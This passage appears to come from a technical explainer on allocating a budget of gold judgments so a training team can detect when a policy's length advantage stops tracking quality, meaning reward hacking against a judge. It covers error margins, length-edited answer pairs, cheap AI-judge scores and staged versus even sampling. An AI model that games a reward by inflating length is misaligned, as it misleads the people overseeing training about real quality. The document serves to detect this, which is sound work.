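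Excluding the judgments that set off the warning, the 500 new ones give a standard error of 0.07 for the change, enough to detect a complete loss 99% of the time. The 95% interval for the late slope alone is about ±0.10, so it may still include a small benefit.

The final confirmation uses stored answers from the starting checkpoint and new ones from the suspect checkpoint. An editor changes the length of each answer by two standard deviations. The gold judge should prefer the longer version about 75% of the time at the starting checkpoint, and about 50% at the suspect checkpoint if length has decoupled from quality. With 150 pairs, the estimate for the suspect checkpoint has a margin of error of eight percentage points.

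A false warning adds $2,500 to the cost if the real change comes later. If there is no warning, the team has 800 judgments left and can use some of them on the last checkpoint to check that it hasn't missed a decline.

Cheap scores could stretch this budget. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or four cents each. At that price, scoring 1,000 responses at a checkpoint costs $40. If the within-prompt correlation with gold is 0.5, the scores make the 100 gold judgments as informative as about 129, and the extra 29 would cost $145 to buy. If the correlation has fallen to 0.2, the gain is only about four judgments, which would cost roughly $20, so the scores are no longer worth buying for this purpose.

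At the same price per judgment, an AI model could make all 3,200 gold judgments for $128. A team that trusts its AI judge therefore has little reason to ration judgments, and needs human graders mainly to check that the judge is reliable.

Dividing the same 3,200 judgments evenly would give 160 to every checkpoint. If the team compares each checkpoint only with the first, a complete loss then has a 67% chance of triggering an immediate warning. The staged plan achieves almost the same chance with 2,400 judgments because a precise starting measurement improves every later comparison.

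Spreading the judgments evenly works better than the staged plan if the slope is stable over the first four checkpoints and the team averages those four slopes to form the baseline. The chance of an immediate warning then rises to 86%, compared with 71% for the staged plan with the same averaging. Larger samples at every checkpoint also make it easier to date the change afterwards.

But the even plan leaves no judgments in reserve for following up a warning. The team would have to train through three more checkpoints, or 15% of the run, to collect 480 new judgments, and it would have no rewritten pairs to test whether length itself had stopped helping. The staged plan is therefore better when a team has to decide whether to stop a run, though the even plan is better for studying one that has already finished.
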